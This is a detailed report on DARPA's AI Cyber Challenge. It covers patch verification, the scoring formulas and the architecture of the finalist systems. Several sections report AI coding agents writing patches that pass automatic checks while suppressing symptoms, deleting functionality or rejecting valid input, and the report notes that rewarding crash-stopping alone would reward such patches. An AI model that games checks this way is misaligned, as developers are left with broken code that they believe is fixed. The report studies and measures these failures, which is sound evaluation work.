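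A project's own tests probably cover the code around a flaw poorly. If the developers had tested an overlong name with a sanitizer switched on, they would have found the missing comparison themselves. The organisers had an advantage with planted vulnerabilities because they knew what they had broken and could write tests around it.

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available checks, whether or not it is correct. *PatchIsland*, which describes the patching system of the winning team, Team Atlanta, warns that a plausible patch may only suppress the symptom, for instance by removing a critical function. The team's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* describes patching as only partially verifiable, because a system can check plausibility but can't fully verify correctness. Patching therefore fits Wei's conditions for a good training task less well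 than finding vulnerabilities does. The checks are quick and many can run at once, but passing them isn't a close measure of the patch's real quality.

This problem is older than language models. GenProg, an early repair system, made random changes to a program and kept those that helped it pass its tests. In 2015 Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems. The overwhelming majority of the plausible patches were wrong, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), and most of the patches simply deleted functionality, according to *PAGENT* (2025).

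### Manual reviews of patches for the competition's flaws

Language models write far better patches than GenProg did, but many of their plausible patches are still wrong. After the competition, Zhang and colleagues tested two coding agents on the 63 planted vulnerabilities. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent, with a model from early 2025, and MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent from Team Atlanta's system. For each vulnerability, each agent received a working proof and the crash report, and had three runs with up to three patches per run. The researchers checked automatically whether each patch built, stopped the crash and passed the functionality tests. Two experts then examined the patches that passed all three checks.

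Claude Code produced plausible patches for 53 of the 63 vulnerabilities, but the experts rejected 20 of them (38%). They also rejected 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). Claude Code therefore correctly repaired 52% of the vulnerabilities, though 84% would have counted as repaired under the automatic checks alone.

The experts found several kinds of mistake:

- **Changed behaviour.** A patch to the image library libavif stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colours. Like truncation in the toy function, it made the program produce bad data without any sign of an error.
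- **Suppressed symptoms.** Faced with an endless loop, agents often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions and left the cause of the loop in place.
- **Incomplete repairs.** In some cases involving pointers to memory that the program had already released, agents corrected the code that called a faulty memory function and left the function itself alone. Other callers could still run into the same fault.
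- **New bugs.** One patch for the double free in systemd removed a call that released memory, so the program leaked memory instead.

The competing systems' own patches are harder to assess. Zhang and colleagues report that 84% of the 37 counted patches from Team Atlanta were accurate, as were 79% of the 24 from Trail of Bits and all 11 from Shellphish. Theori and the Fuzzing Brain team each submitted about 60 patches, of which 32% and 23%, respectively, were accurate. Their accuracy was low largely because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges.

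Zhang and colleagues treat the two leading teams' shortfalls in accuracy, 16% and 21%, as semantic error rates and compare them with the coding agents' 38% to 46%. The comparison is doubtful because, under DARPA's rules, a patch also counted as inaccurate if it failed to build or did not stop the known crashes. The teams' figures therefore probably include many patches that failed the organisers' checks, whereas the agents' figures count only patches that had passed every automatic check.

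For the same reason, neither set of figures gives an error rate for the 43 planted vulnerabilities that DARPA counts as patched. Those patches had to withstand proofs from several teams and possible human review. These steps should have removed some of the errors that got past the simpler checks in the experiment, but neither would reliably catch a patch that subtly changed what the program does.

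Newer models do better. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the experiment with ten combinations of agent software and model, all current in February 2026. Each combination had up to three attempts per vulnerability and received the error message after a failed attempt. The team reviewed all 630 patches by hand. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities, up from 33 for Claude Code in the earlier experiment. Between 20% and 40% of the plausible patches were still wrong, depending on the combination. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

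In total, 145 patches passed every automatic check but were wrong. Of these, 55 changed how the program normally behaves, another 38 treated a symptom rather than the cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak. The automatic checks in this study replayed only one crashing input per flaw, so crashing inputs from other teams might have exposed some of the patches with weak checks. They would not have exposed the patches that changed normal behaviour, because that change causes no crash.

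The reviewers disagreed among themselves about four patches, which they considered reasonable but imperfect. Even expert review is not a perfect oracle.

### Stronger automatic checks

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since tried to close the gap with better tests. It tested 11 agents, including the top three systems from AIxCC, on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The researchers wrote a reference patch for each vulnerability by hand, then used fuzzing to generate both inputs that caused variants of the original crash and harmless inputs. A patched program had to run without crashing on the first set, give the same output as the program with the reference patch on the second, and pass the project's own tests.

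On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but passed all the checks in only 45.3%. The two rates were 92.0% and 48.4% for Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, 72.3% and 42.7% for Buttercup, and 46.5% and 29.6% for RoboDuck. All three systems ran on newer models than they had in the competition. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose vulnerabilities whose correct repair lies outside the functions named in the crash report, so these rates do not describe patching in general. An agent that only adds a check where the program crashed will usually get these vulnerabilities wrong.

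The crash test was also a poor way to rank the agents. One agent running GPT-5 stopped 96.2% of the original crashes, while the same agent software with Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped 77.9%. On the full set of checks, the Gemini version did slightly better, at 44.1% against 42.3%. A developer who trained a model to stop crashes might likewise reward the wrong patches.

Some failures closely match the toy patches. In the network library nDPI, Buttercup prevented an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections. Other agents added conditions so broad that the patched code rejected valid inputs, as the 8-byte limit does.

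Without the output comparison, the average success rate would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. Shen and colleagues examined the 18 patches from OpenAI's Codex agent that failed only this check, and all were wrong.

But even this method would miss truncation in the toy function. The comparison uses only inputs that don't crash the unpatched program, and every overlong name crashes it. For those names, the method requires only that the patched program doesn't crash. It would catch the 8-byte limit, which changes the output for valid names, but it would accept the truncated name "Alexandra Robins" unless one of the project's own tests covered the case. When the researchers reviewed patches that had passed every check, they found that about 7% of those from Codex and Atlantis still left part of the underlying cause in place.

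The comparison also needs a correct patch, which someone repairing a new vulnerability doesn't have. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the unpatched one in such cases, but this would penalise a patch that rightly changes the program's behaviour.

Iranmanesh and colleagues built a system that needs no reference patch during the repair. One AI agent writes a patch and another attacks the patched program. Any attack that works becomes an extra test for the next version. In 41% of runs on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, the attacking agent found a new way to exploit the same flaw after the patch had blocked the original attack. Repairing those gaps raised the share of separately prepared attacks that the final patches blocked to 84.7%, from 78.1% for a single attempt by Claude Code. When the attacker finds nothing, though, the patch may be complete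 or the search may have been too short. The attacker also looks only for ways to exploit the program, so the system relies on ordinary regression tests to detect broken features.

Human review can catch more, but it is slow. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) reports that it takes 16 minutes per patch and treats that as too slow for every candidate, so human raters see only the patches that pass automatic checks, including up to 12 hours of fuzzing. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, generating Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model use, and checking them by hand took one person a week. Checking the patches probably cost more than producing them, which is the reverse of the asymmetry Wei's argument starts from.

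People also write plausible patches that turn out to be wrong. In 2016 the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library, patched a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside the folder it was being unpacked into. Their patch checked that each file's path began with that folder's path. This blocked the reported attack, but an archive unpacked into `target` could still write to a neighbouring folder called `target_EVIL`, because its path begins the same way. The developers added the missing path separator to the check more than nine years later. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists similar cases in widely used Python software, including an incomplete repair to PyYAML that later allowed attackers to run their own code.

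An older study of security patches, cited in *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025), found that about 12% were defective: 7% did not fully remove the vulnerability and 5% introduced a new one. The agents' error rates on the competition's flaws were higher, but part of the difference may come from how the patches were reviewed. The experts who checked the agents' patches had the organisers' information about each planted flaw, while a defect in an ordinary patch can go unnoticed for years, as the one in plexus-utils did.

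## How the checks were turned into points

Each check on a proof or patch was pass or fail. To rank the seven finalists, DARPA combined hundreds of these verdicts into one weighted score per team. According to Zhang and colleagues, the weights reflected how much each result would help a software developer, not how hard it was to produce. A system that earned more points for patches than for proofs was therefore not necessarily better at patching.

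### The final's formula

A team's total was the sum of its scores on the separate challenges. DARPA's rules give the score for one challenge as:

Challenge score = accuracy multiplier × (proofs + patches + assessments + bundles)

During some challenges, the organisers sent out reports of possible flaws. An assessment was a system's verdict on one of these reports. In a bundle, a system stated that certain items concerned the same flaw, for example that a patch repaired the flaw exposed by a particular proof. The table gives the value of each correct submission.

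| Submission | At the start | At the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 |
| Assessment of a report | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bundle of proof and patch | 4 | 2 |
| Bundle of proof, patch and report | 7 | 5 |

Proofs, patches and assessments lost value steadily over time, according to a time factor of 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time). Systems had 12 hours for a full scan and six for a delta scan. For an assessment, the clock started when the report arrived.

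A bundle that linked a proof and a patch earned half their combined value. Linking a report as well added 3 points. A report linked only to a proof earned 1 point, and one linked only to a patch earned 2. If any link was wrong, the bundle's value became negative. DARPA's rules gave no report bonus to a wrong bundle, which limits the loss to 4 points, although Zhang and colleagues put the maximum at 7. If the link was wrong because the patch had failed, the patch was worth zero, so the team lost at most 1 point on the bundle.

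The accuracy multiplier was 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total number of accurate and inaccurate ones in that challenge. Some submissions counted as neither.

| Submission | Accurate | Inaccurate | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | One reproducible proof per flaw | The crash did not recur | Reproducible duplicates |
| Patch | Selected for scoring | Did not apply, build or repair a known flaw, or duplicated another patch | Failed only the functionality tests |
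| Assessment | The last answer, if right | A wrong answer, or one the system later replaced | None |
| Bundle | All links right | A wrong link, or a duplicate | None |

### A worked score

Suppose the overflow in `read_name` is the only flaw in a delta-scan challenge, so the system has six hours.

1. After an hour and a half, the system submits a valid proof. The time factor is 0.5 + 4.5/12 = 0.875, so the proof earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points.
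2. After two hours, the organisers send a report that describes the overflow correctly. The system confirms the report an hour later, when three of the remaining four hours are left. The time factor is 0.5 + 3/8 = 0.875, and the assessment earns 0.875 points.
3. After three hours, the system submits a patch that passes every check. The time factor is 0.5 + 3/12 = 0.75, so the patch earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points.
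4. The system bundles the proof, the patch and the report. Half of 1.75 + 4.5 is 3.125, and the report adds 3, so the bundle earns 6.125 points.

These add up to 13.25 points. If the system had also submitted one patch that failed to stop the crash, four of its five submissions would be accurate. Then r would be 0.8, the multiplier would be 0.9984, and the challenge score would fall to 13.23.

The next table keeps the four accurate submissions and adds more failed patches. Its last column uses the harsher multiplier, 1 − (1 − r)², from an earlier version of the rules, DARPA's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (March 2025).

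| Failed patches | r | Multiplier | Challenge score | Multiplier under the March rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 13.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 13.23 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 12.42 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 11.53 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 7.82 | 0.36 |
| 36 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 4.56 | 0.19 |

A system with as many failures as successes would lose only 6% of its points. One with sixteen failures and four successes would lose 41%.

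Lacrosse's real score is a simple example of the same arithmetic, because its system earned points on only one flaw. The proof, patch and bundle for that flaw earned 10.73 points in total. About 43% of Lacrosse's submissions were accurate, so the total was multiplied by 0.893, giving a final score of 9.59.

### What the rules rewarded

Patching a flaw earned teams many more points than finding one. A team got 2 points for an immediate proof of a flaw, and 12 in total if it also submitted an immediate patch and a bundle linking the proof to the patch.

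The rules also favoured speed over caution. In a six-hour challenge, half an hour of extra testing reduced a patch's value by 0.25 points and the value of its bundle by another 0.125. In the worked example, a single failed patch took away only 0.02 points through the multiplier, so the accuracy penalty gave a system little reason to hold back a doubtful patch. A better reason to test was that a patch scored nothing if it later failed against another team's proof. Most teams submitted early, usually in the first quarter of the time allowed.

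DARPA introduced the penalty to stop systems from guessing or using the scoring server to check their answers. But the multiplier applied to each challenge separately, so a system could guess freely on any challenge where it had no points to lose. DARPA loosened the rules further in June, when it stopped counting duplicate proofs as inaccurate. Extra proofs were useful to the organisers, who tested patches against them.

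The formula could also award fewer points for better engineering. A patch earned at most 6 points, however many flaws it repaired. Separate patches for the five repeated overflows in shadowsocks-libev could earn 30 points in total, while a single patch for all five could earn 6. DARPA said it wanted to reward specific patches and would first prefer narrow ones when choosing among a system's patches.

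A system could also submit a patch for a flaw it had not proved. The patch could earn the full 6 points if it stopped other teams' or the organisers' proofs of the flaw from working. If nobody had a proof, the organisers had no known flaw to credit it with fixing, so the patch counted as inaccurate even if it repaired a real one. Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse took this risk, but their systems limited how many of these patches they submitted and held them back. Lacrosse's system waited until 30 minutes before the deadline, by which time a patch had lost almost half its value.

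### Judging reports and linking findings

A static analyser examines source code without running it and flags places that look dangerous. Many of its warnings are false alarms, so developers spend time checking them. The organisers imitated this work by sending the systems reports in SARIF, a standard format for such tools' output. Each report named a type of flaw and a place in the code. The system had to answer "correct" if that flaw was in that place, and "incorrect" otherwise. It also had to justify its answer in writing, but the rules required only that the justification not be blank.

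The final included 13 reports, eight valid and five invalid. The organisers knew which were valid, and for each of those they withheld a proof that triggered the flaw. A system could often confirm a valid report itself by finding an input that caused the described crash. It had no equivalent test for an invalid report, because failing to find a crash does not show that the code is sound.

Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits answered a report only when one of their proofs matched it, and they never answered "incorrect". Fuzzing Brain did the same, but also let a language model confirm some reports that no proof matched. Because none of the three answered "incorrect", they could not earn points on the five false alarms. Trail of Bits answered only one report and Fuzzing Brain seven, all correctly. Deciding whether a proof fits a report takes some judgement, and Team Atlanta got two of its eight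 answers wrong because its system matched real crashes to reports that did not describe them.

Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse relied mainly on a language model to judge whether each report was correct. Theori's system compared each report with its own list of suspected flaws. If it found no match, it initially answered "incorrect" and changed its answer if new evidence appeared. 42-b3yond-6ug did best, with 10 of 13 right, followed by Shellphish with nine. A system that always answered "correct" would have got eight right, so these results are weak evidence that the models could recognise false alarms.

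Running code helped least with the false alarms in the final, which makes them interesting for the verifiability thesis. But there were only five, each worth at most 1 point. Assessments of all kinds supplied about 3% of the points that the finalists earned before penalties, so a system could do very badly on the false alarms and still win.

Bundles counted for far more, about a quarter of all points. The organisers could check most links by running code. A patch had to stop the crash caused by the proof in its bundle, and a proof linked to a report had to expose the same flaw as the proof the organisers had held back. Zhang and colleagues count 91 correct bundles out of 99. Of the other eight, seven failed because the patch did not work, and only one linked items that did not belong together.

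This high success rate is not strong evidence of reasoning, because the systems wrote most of their patches in response to particular proofs, so it was already clear which items belonged together. In practice, the bundle score mostly gave teams more points for proofs and patches that had already passed their own checks.

### The semifinal's formula

In the semifinal, systems earned points only for proofs and patches. DARPA's *ASC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) gives the formula:

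Team score = diversity multiplier × accuracy multiplier × [α log₁₀(1 + V/α) + βP]

Here V is the total for discoveries and P is the total for patches, with each success worth 1 point. The constants α and β set the weights, but the guide does not give their values. Because of the logarithm, each discovery added less than the one before, while every patch added the same amount, so a team could gain more in the long run by patching.

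The diversity multiplier ran from 1 to 2 and rewarded systems that handled many types of flaw. It was also logarithmic, so the first few types counted most. If the challenges contained seven types and a system found and patched three of them, its multiplier would be 1.67.

The semifinal's accuracy multiplier depended on how many of a team's submissions were rejected across the whole event, not on the share rejected in each challenge. Many bad patches on one project would therefore reduce the points a team had earned on every other project. DARPA also counted duplicate proofs as inaccurate. Speed mattered only as the last of four tie-breakers. In the final, DARPA dropped the diversity multiplier, added the time factor and confined the accuracy penalty to the challenge where the mistakes occurred.

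### The final scores

Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* gives each team's category scores before the accuracy multiplier was applied. The table rounds these scores and adds their sum for each team.

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Assessments | Bundles | Sum | Accurate submissions | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | 393.2 | 91% | 392.8 |
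| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | 220.0 | 89% | 219.4 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | 227.0 | 44% | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | 167.2 | 54% | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 136.0 | 95% | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 105.4 | 89% | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 43% | 9.6 |

The penalty changed the order of the teams only once. Theori had 7 points more than Trail of Bits before the penalty and almost 9 fewer after it, so it finished third instead of second and won $1.5 million less. Theori lost about 7% of its points, which was still mild given that more than half of its counted submissions were inaccurate.

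Team Atlanta won by 173 points. It led Trail of Bits by about 70 points in patches, 71 in bundles, 27 in proofs and 5 in assessments. Since most bundles depended on a working patch, the lead seems at first to show that Team Atlanta's system was much better at patching.

Much of the difference, however, came from how long the systems kept running. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Zhang and colleagues found that Team Atlanta already led by late in the second phase, but built most of its margin afterwards, when its closest competitors had stopped working. The organisers' records show no activity from Trail of Bits' system after the third phase or from Theori's after the fourth, so neither earned points in the phases that followed.

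The Java challenges allow a fairer comparison, because the organisers released all but one of the planted Java flaws in the first two phases, when most systems were still active. On Java, Team Atlanta scored 122.1 points and Theori 106.3, a lead of 15%, compared with 86% across the whole final. Theori scored higher on Java proofs, with 31.6 points against 27.0. The comparison is still imperfect, because Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge based on Apache POI.

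A bug also explains much of the result for 42-b3yond-6ug, which had the second-highest score for proofs but came sixth. The bug was in the part of its system that submitted patches. It limited the team's patch score to 14.2 points, and the missing patches also left the team with fewer bundles.

Cost did not affect a team's score as long as the team stayed within its budget. Team Atlanta's system used about $103,000 of computing and model credits, Trail of Bits' about $40,000 and Theori's about $32,000. Running time also explains part of these differences, because a system stops spending when it stops running.

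Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. They base this on tests of an ordinary fuzzer and simple patching agents in a laboratory, where the tools did not have to manage dozens of challenges at once. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which system's AI was best at finding or repairing flaws. The results on individual flaws are more useful for judging that than the total scores.

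## How the finalists' systems used the checks

A team loses no points when a language model suggests useless inputs, as long as the team's system tests each one before submitting it. All seven finalist teams relied on this. They differed in how they divided the search between language models and conventional fuzzing, and in how closely they imitated the organisers' checks.

### The common loop

Zhang and colleagues studied the code of all seven systems. The designs differ in many details, and some leave out a step, but most follow this loop:

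1. A language model, a static analyser or a list of risky functions picks out suspicious code.
2. A fuzzer varies existing inputs, and a language model writes new ones.
3. The system runs each input through a harness with a sanitizer switched on. It keeps any input that triggers a report. The fuzzer also keeps inputs that reach new code, so that it can vary them further.
4. The system compares the crash with those it already has and submits the input if the crash looks new.
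5. A language model reads the crash report and the related code, and drafts a patch.
6. The system rebuilds the program, replays the proof and runs any functionality tests it has. If something fails, the model receives the error and tries again.
7. The system submits a patch that passes.

The toy function `read_name` shows how running the input filters out a model's mistakes. Suppose a model tries to overflow the 16-byte buffer with a message of 17 As but doesn't account for the first byte giving the length. The computer stores the letter A as the number 65, so the function reads a length of 65. The message is shorter than that, so the function returns without copying anything. Nothing crashes, so the system discards the input. The mistake wastes a little computing time and the price of one answer from the model.

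In most systems, the model wrote a short Python program that generated the input, rather than writing the bytes directly. This makes sense because a program can count, compress and encode data exactly, while language models often make mistakes at these tasks.

### Guessing what the organisers would accept

A system could imitate the organisers' check of proofs almost perfectly. Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, replayed each input in an environment identical to the organisers'. Kim and colleagues explain that Atlantis read the program's exit code, which distinguishes sanitizer reports, timeouts and exhausted memory. In delta-scan tasks, it also confirmed that the input did not crash the earlier version of the program.

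This care helped Team Atlanta. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers accepted all 43 of its counted proofs but only 34 of the 55 from Theori, whose bad proofs, like its bad patches, came mostly in bursts. Both teams had access to the same crash test, so a good check filters out mistakes only if the system applies it the way the judge does.

Patches were harder, and the teams tried several substitutes for the judge-side checks they faced:

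- **More proofs.** Shellphish's system tested a patch against as many as 20 proofs of the same flaw. Fuzzing Brain's used one proof while drafting and up to five before submitting.
- **More fuzzing.** Shellphish fuzzed the patched program for five minutes to look for crashes that the patch had missed. Fuzzing Brain did so for 25 seconds, and only for patches that had no proof.
- **A second opinion.** Three systems asked a language model whether the patch repaired the underlying cause. This is a guess and not an oracle, since the judging model can share the misunderstanding that produced the patch.

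42-b3yond-6ug did not run the projects' own tests. Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems used multiple proofs, fuzzing after the patch, a model that reviewed failed attempts, or some combination of these. This is weak evidence that any one method worked, because there were only seven teams and they also differed in many other ways.

To avoid submitting duplicate patches, systems also had to guess which crashes the organisers would treat as one flaw. Four teams' systems calculated a small set of patches that together stopped all their known crashes. Shellphish's system then waited at least an hour for more proofs to come in before submitting. The other three submitted immediately after the calculation, which kept the patch's value high but left less time to discover an overlap.

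Atlantis used the chance to revise patches that failed the functionality tests. In the final, six of its 48 patches failed them. Its second patch for a flaw in the web server library Mongoose passed, and so did its third for a flaw in Tika, but all three of its patches for a flaw in PDFBox failed.

Passing the tests did not guarantee points. Kim and colleagues report that Atlantis submitted plausible patches for 42 apparent vulnerabilities, and the organisers gave credit for 31. The team never learned which patches didn't score. Some may have been wrong, and others may have duplicated a repair that had already earned points.

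### Atlantis, an ensemble of methods

Team Atlanta included any technique in its system, Atlantis, that found something the others missed. Atlantis had separate bug-finding systems for C and Java, and a third, Multilang, that handled both. It gave each challenge its own group of machines so a failure on one would not stop work on the rest.

The C system combined three fuzzers. The team's customised LibAFL was the fastest but broke down easily, AFL++ was steadier, and libFuzzer, the standard choice in OSS-Fuzz, was the slowest and most reliable. The fuzzers normally ran in 20-minute turns. If LibAFL failed more than ten times in one turn, the system switched to AFL++, then to libFuzzer if necessary. Language models had a supporting role. One used the harness to identify the kind of input the program expected, then chose matching examples from a library the team had collected from more than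 400 open-source projects.

The Java system started from potentially dangerous calls, such as one that runs an operating-system command, and searched for paths to them from a harness. A language model then wrote an input meant to follow one of these paths. If nothing crashed, the system used a debugger to find how far along the path the input had got. On a path with four locations, an input that reached the second scored 0.4, one that reached the dangerous call without triggering the flaw scored 0.8, and only one that triggered the flaw scored 1. The system then gave the model the point where the input had left the path.

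These scores meet Wei's fifth condition, that a check can rank attempts. The organisers' test could only pass or fail an input, but the team built a graded check from the same program. Fuzzers do something similar when they keep inputs that reach new code.

Multilang had six ways of generating inputs, and the team built some to work without language models in case the money ran out or a provider failed. In one method, a model read the harness once and wrote a description of the input format, which ordinary code then used to generate many inputs. In the method that relied most on models, a group of agents traced function calls, listed suspected bugs, and wrote inputs or input-generating programs to target them.

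Multilang's fuzzer also used the code the agents had flagged to choose inputs, but not every time. Half the time, it favoured inputs that had reached more of the flagged code. A quarter of the time, it chose among all inputs that had reached any flagged line, and a quarter of the time it chose completely at random. This limited the damage if the agents had flagged the wrong code.

Atlantis had eight patching agents with different designs and stopped once any of them produced a plausible patch. MultiRetrieval, which repeatedly looks up missing code, performed best in the final's logs, with plausible patches for 29 of the 36 vulnerabilities it attempted. Kim and colleagues compare this with the 42 that the ensemble patched and conclude that combining agents was crucial. The comparison puts MultiRetrieval at a slight disadvantage because it has no recorded attempt at the other six, but patching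 all six would have brought its total to only 35.

The success rates of the individual agents are less informative. Aider, an open-source coding agent, patched only one of the eight vulnerabilities it tried, but Atlantis mostly used it after other agents had failed, so it faced the harder cases.

### Buttercup, fixed steps and cheaper models

Trail of Bits gave language models a narrower role. In its DEF CON talk, the team said its guiding principle was to use conventional software analysis where it works well and AI for problems that suit AI. The engineers therefore divided the work into fixed steps and used a model only where conventional analysis did not work well enough.

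Buttercup searched for vulnerabilities mainly by fuzzing. According to Help Net Security's *Buttercup*, the system used Google's existing fuzzing software, with libFuzzer for C and Jazzer for Java. Language models wrote the fuzzer's starting inputs and other inputs meant to reach functions just beyond the code it had already reached. A model could also write proofs directly, with guidance on particular types of vulnerability. Buttercup let the model decide what to attack while writing a proof, whereas most of its competitors first compiled a list of suspected bugs.

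Buttercup used four agents to patch bugs. The first identified the cause of the crash, the second planned the repair and the third wrote it. If any step failed, the fourth examined the failure and suggested a correction. Buttercup tested each patch against up to 15 proofs for each sanitizer.

Trail of Bits says on its product page that Buttercup proves each bug and verifies each fix before reporting it. But in the final, the organisers counted 3 of its 31 proofs as inaccurate. The inaccurate proofs are more surprising than its inaccurate patches, because patches also had to pass checks that Buttercup could not run.

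Buttercup mostly used the mid-priced models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. It sent them 12.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words), three times as many as Atlantis sent to its models, but spent less money. Kim and colleagues suggest that Atlantis's stronger models may have contributed to its better results. Because Buttercup stopped early, the final's results cannot show whether they did.

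### RoboDuck, language models first

Theori's *Building effective LLM agents* describes the obvious design for the competition as one where a fuzzer finds crashes and a language model repairs them. Theori calls this "fuzzing-first" and thinks it could support a competitive system but makes little use of what models can do.

RoboDuck was organised around a list of suspected bugs. Language models and Infer, a static analyser from Meta, proposed candidates. In delta-scan tasks, two agents examined the code change in parallel. One received the full change, and the other received only the files the compiler used.

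The list contained too many false alarms to investigate everything, so RoboDuck ranked the candidates by a language model's confidence in each one. It measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens, which took little compute. RoboDuck used the ranking only to choose which bugs to try to prove, a step that took more compute. The ranking did not check whether a bug was real.

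One agent then wrote an input that reached the suspicious code, and a second tried to make that code fail. Both could run the program and use a debugger. Theori (2025) describes RoboDuck as the only system with a complete process for making proofs without fuzzing or similar techniques. But Zhang and colleagues found that five of the seven systems had agents that wrote proofs, so the difference may be one of emphasis. RoboDuck also ran ordinary fuzzers. When a fuzzer's input reached a suspected bug without triggering it, RoboDuck could pass the input to the second agent.

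RoboDuck's main patching agent wrote the repair and could ask a second agent about the source code. RoboDuck checked its patches against all the proofs it had for the flaw, except when it patched a candidate flaw it had not proved.

### The other four systems

**FuzzingBrain** had a simple structure and 23 strategies for using language models, each in its own Python script. Its conventional part was basic fuzzing on many machines, and the fuzzers didn't share useful inputs with each other. Language models wrote over 90% of the system's code. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) describes a public leaderboard that the team built from the competition's data to compare how well different models find and patch vulnerabilities.

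**Artiphishell**, from Shellphish, had 53 components and covered the widest range of techniques. It was the only system in which language models added notes to the program so the fuzzer could detect progress that ordinary coverage measurements miss, such as a change in an important variable. It combined votes from several tools and models to choose which suspected bugs to pursue.

**BugBuster**, from 42-b3yond-6ug, was closest to the fuzzing-first design. It relied on conventional fuzzing and program analysis to find bugs and used language models mainly to write starting inputs. For patches, it ran one agent in 16 configurations that differed in the information the model received and the randomness of its answers.

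**Lacrosse** coordinated fuzzers and language models through a task distributor written in Lisp, an old programming language associated with AI. The language models flagged suspicious code but did not write proofs. The system instead used what they flagged to write patches, trying cheap models first, then more expensive ones if those failed.

### How much the language models contributed

Every system used language models to write its patches and conventional software to test them. It is less clear how the systems divided the work of finding vulnerabilities between the two. The most detailed evidence comes from Atlantis's logs, which Kim and colleagues used to trace each verified proof to the component that produced the final input. For the flaws each component found, the last column counts the patches that passed testing.

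| Component of Atlantis | Use of language models during the final | Verified proofs | Passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilang: standard fuzzer | None | 58 | 20 |
| Multilang: supplied starting inputs | None | 9 | 2 |
| Multilang: hybrid fuzzer | None | 2 | 1 |
| Multilang: lists of useful values | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Multilang: input-format descriptions | Medium | 8 | 2 |
| Multilang: bug-hunting agents | High | 7 | 4 |
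| C system | Mixed | 18 | 2 |
| Java system | Mixed | 15 | 9 |
| Unknown | Unknown | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 118 | 41 |

Components that used no language model during the final produced 58% of the verified proofs. Multilang's three model-based components produced 13%. At first sight, most of the proofs came from conventional fuzzing.

But some of the proofs show the same flaw. Two harnesses, one for the image library libexif and one for curl, account for 31 of the 118 proofs, and each led to only one passing patch. The patch column is therefore probably closer to a count of distinct flaws. In that column, the share without language models is similar, at 56%, while the Java system's share rises from 13% to 22%.

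The table also credits only the last component in a chain. Suppose a language model writes an input that gets past a complicated file header, and a fuzzer then changes one byte and causes a crash. The fuzzer gets the credit, though it might never have got past the header without help. Kim and colleagues say the components often built on one another's progress in this way. Even the hybrid fuzzer, which solves equations to find inputs that make a program take a particular branch, used descriptions of 13 library functions that a language model had drafted before the competition. The logs are also incomplete because the servers cut some of them short.

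Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the planted flaws fuzzing alone could find. They ran a parallel fuzzer with 16 processor cores on each harness known to expose a planted flaw, for up to six hours per run, and combined the results of three runs. It found 30 of the 40 planted C flaws but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, 14 of them in Java.

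Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain largely to language models. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain had little besides basic fuzzing and language models, yet each found several flaws that the fuzzer alone had missed. Most of the 22 flaws were in delta-scan tasks, where the systems knew which code had changed. Directed fuzzing, a conventional way to steer a fuzzer towards chosen code, doesn't seem to explain the success on these tasks. Only Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug used it, and neither found a delta-scan flaw that all the other systems missed.

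BugBuster's results allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. Its team spent only about $1,100 on language models but scored 49.1 points for proofs in C, just behind Team Atlanta's 52.6. On Java proofs it scored 21.1, well behind RoboDuck's 31.6 and FuzzingBrain's 29.7. Competitors' breakdowns make BugBuster's C result look better than it otherwise would, but its Java result fits the laboratory finding that fuzzing alone does poorly on Java.

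None of this is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component from a system and measures how much worse the system does. The laboratory fuzzer lacked language models, but it also differed from the finalists' systems in other ways. Team Atlanta, for instance, planned for about 3,000 cores on each delta-scan challenge, and some teams had private collections of starting inputs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a longer run or a different fuzzer might have found more. They judged a full ablation too expensive because it would require moving seven very different systems onto one platform and paying for their model use again. *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes a platform for running such systems outside the competition, which could make an ablation easier.

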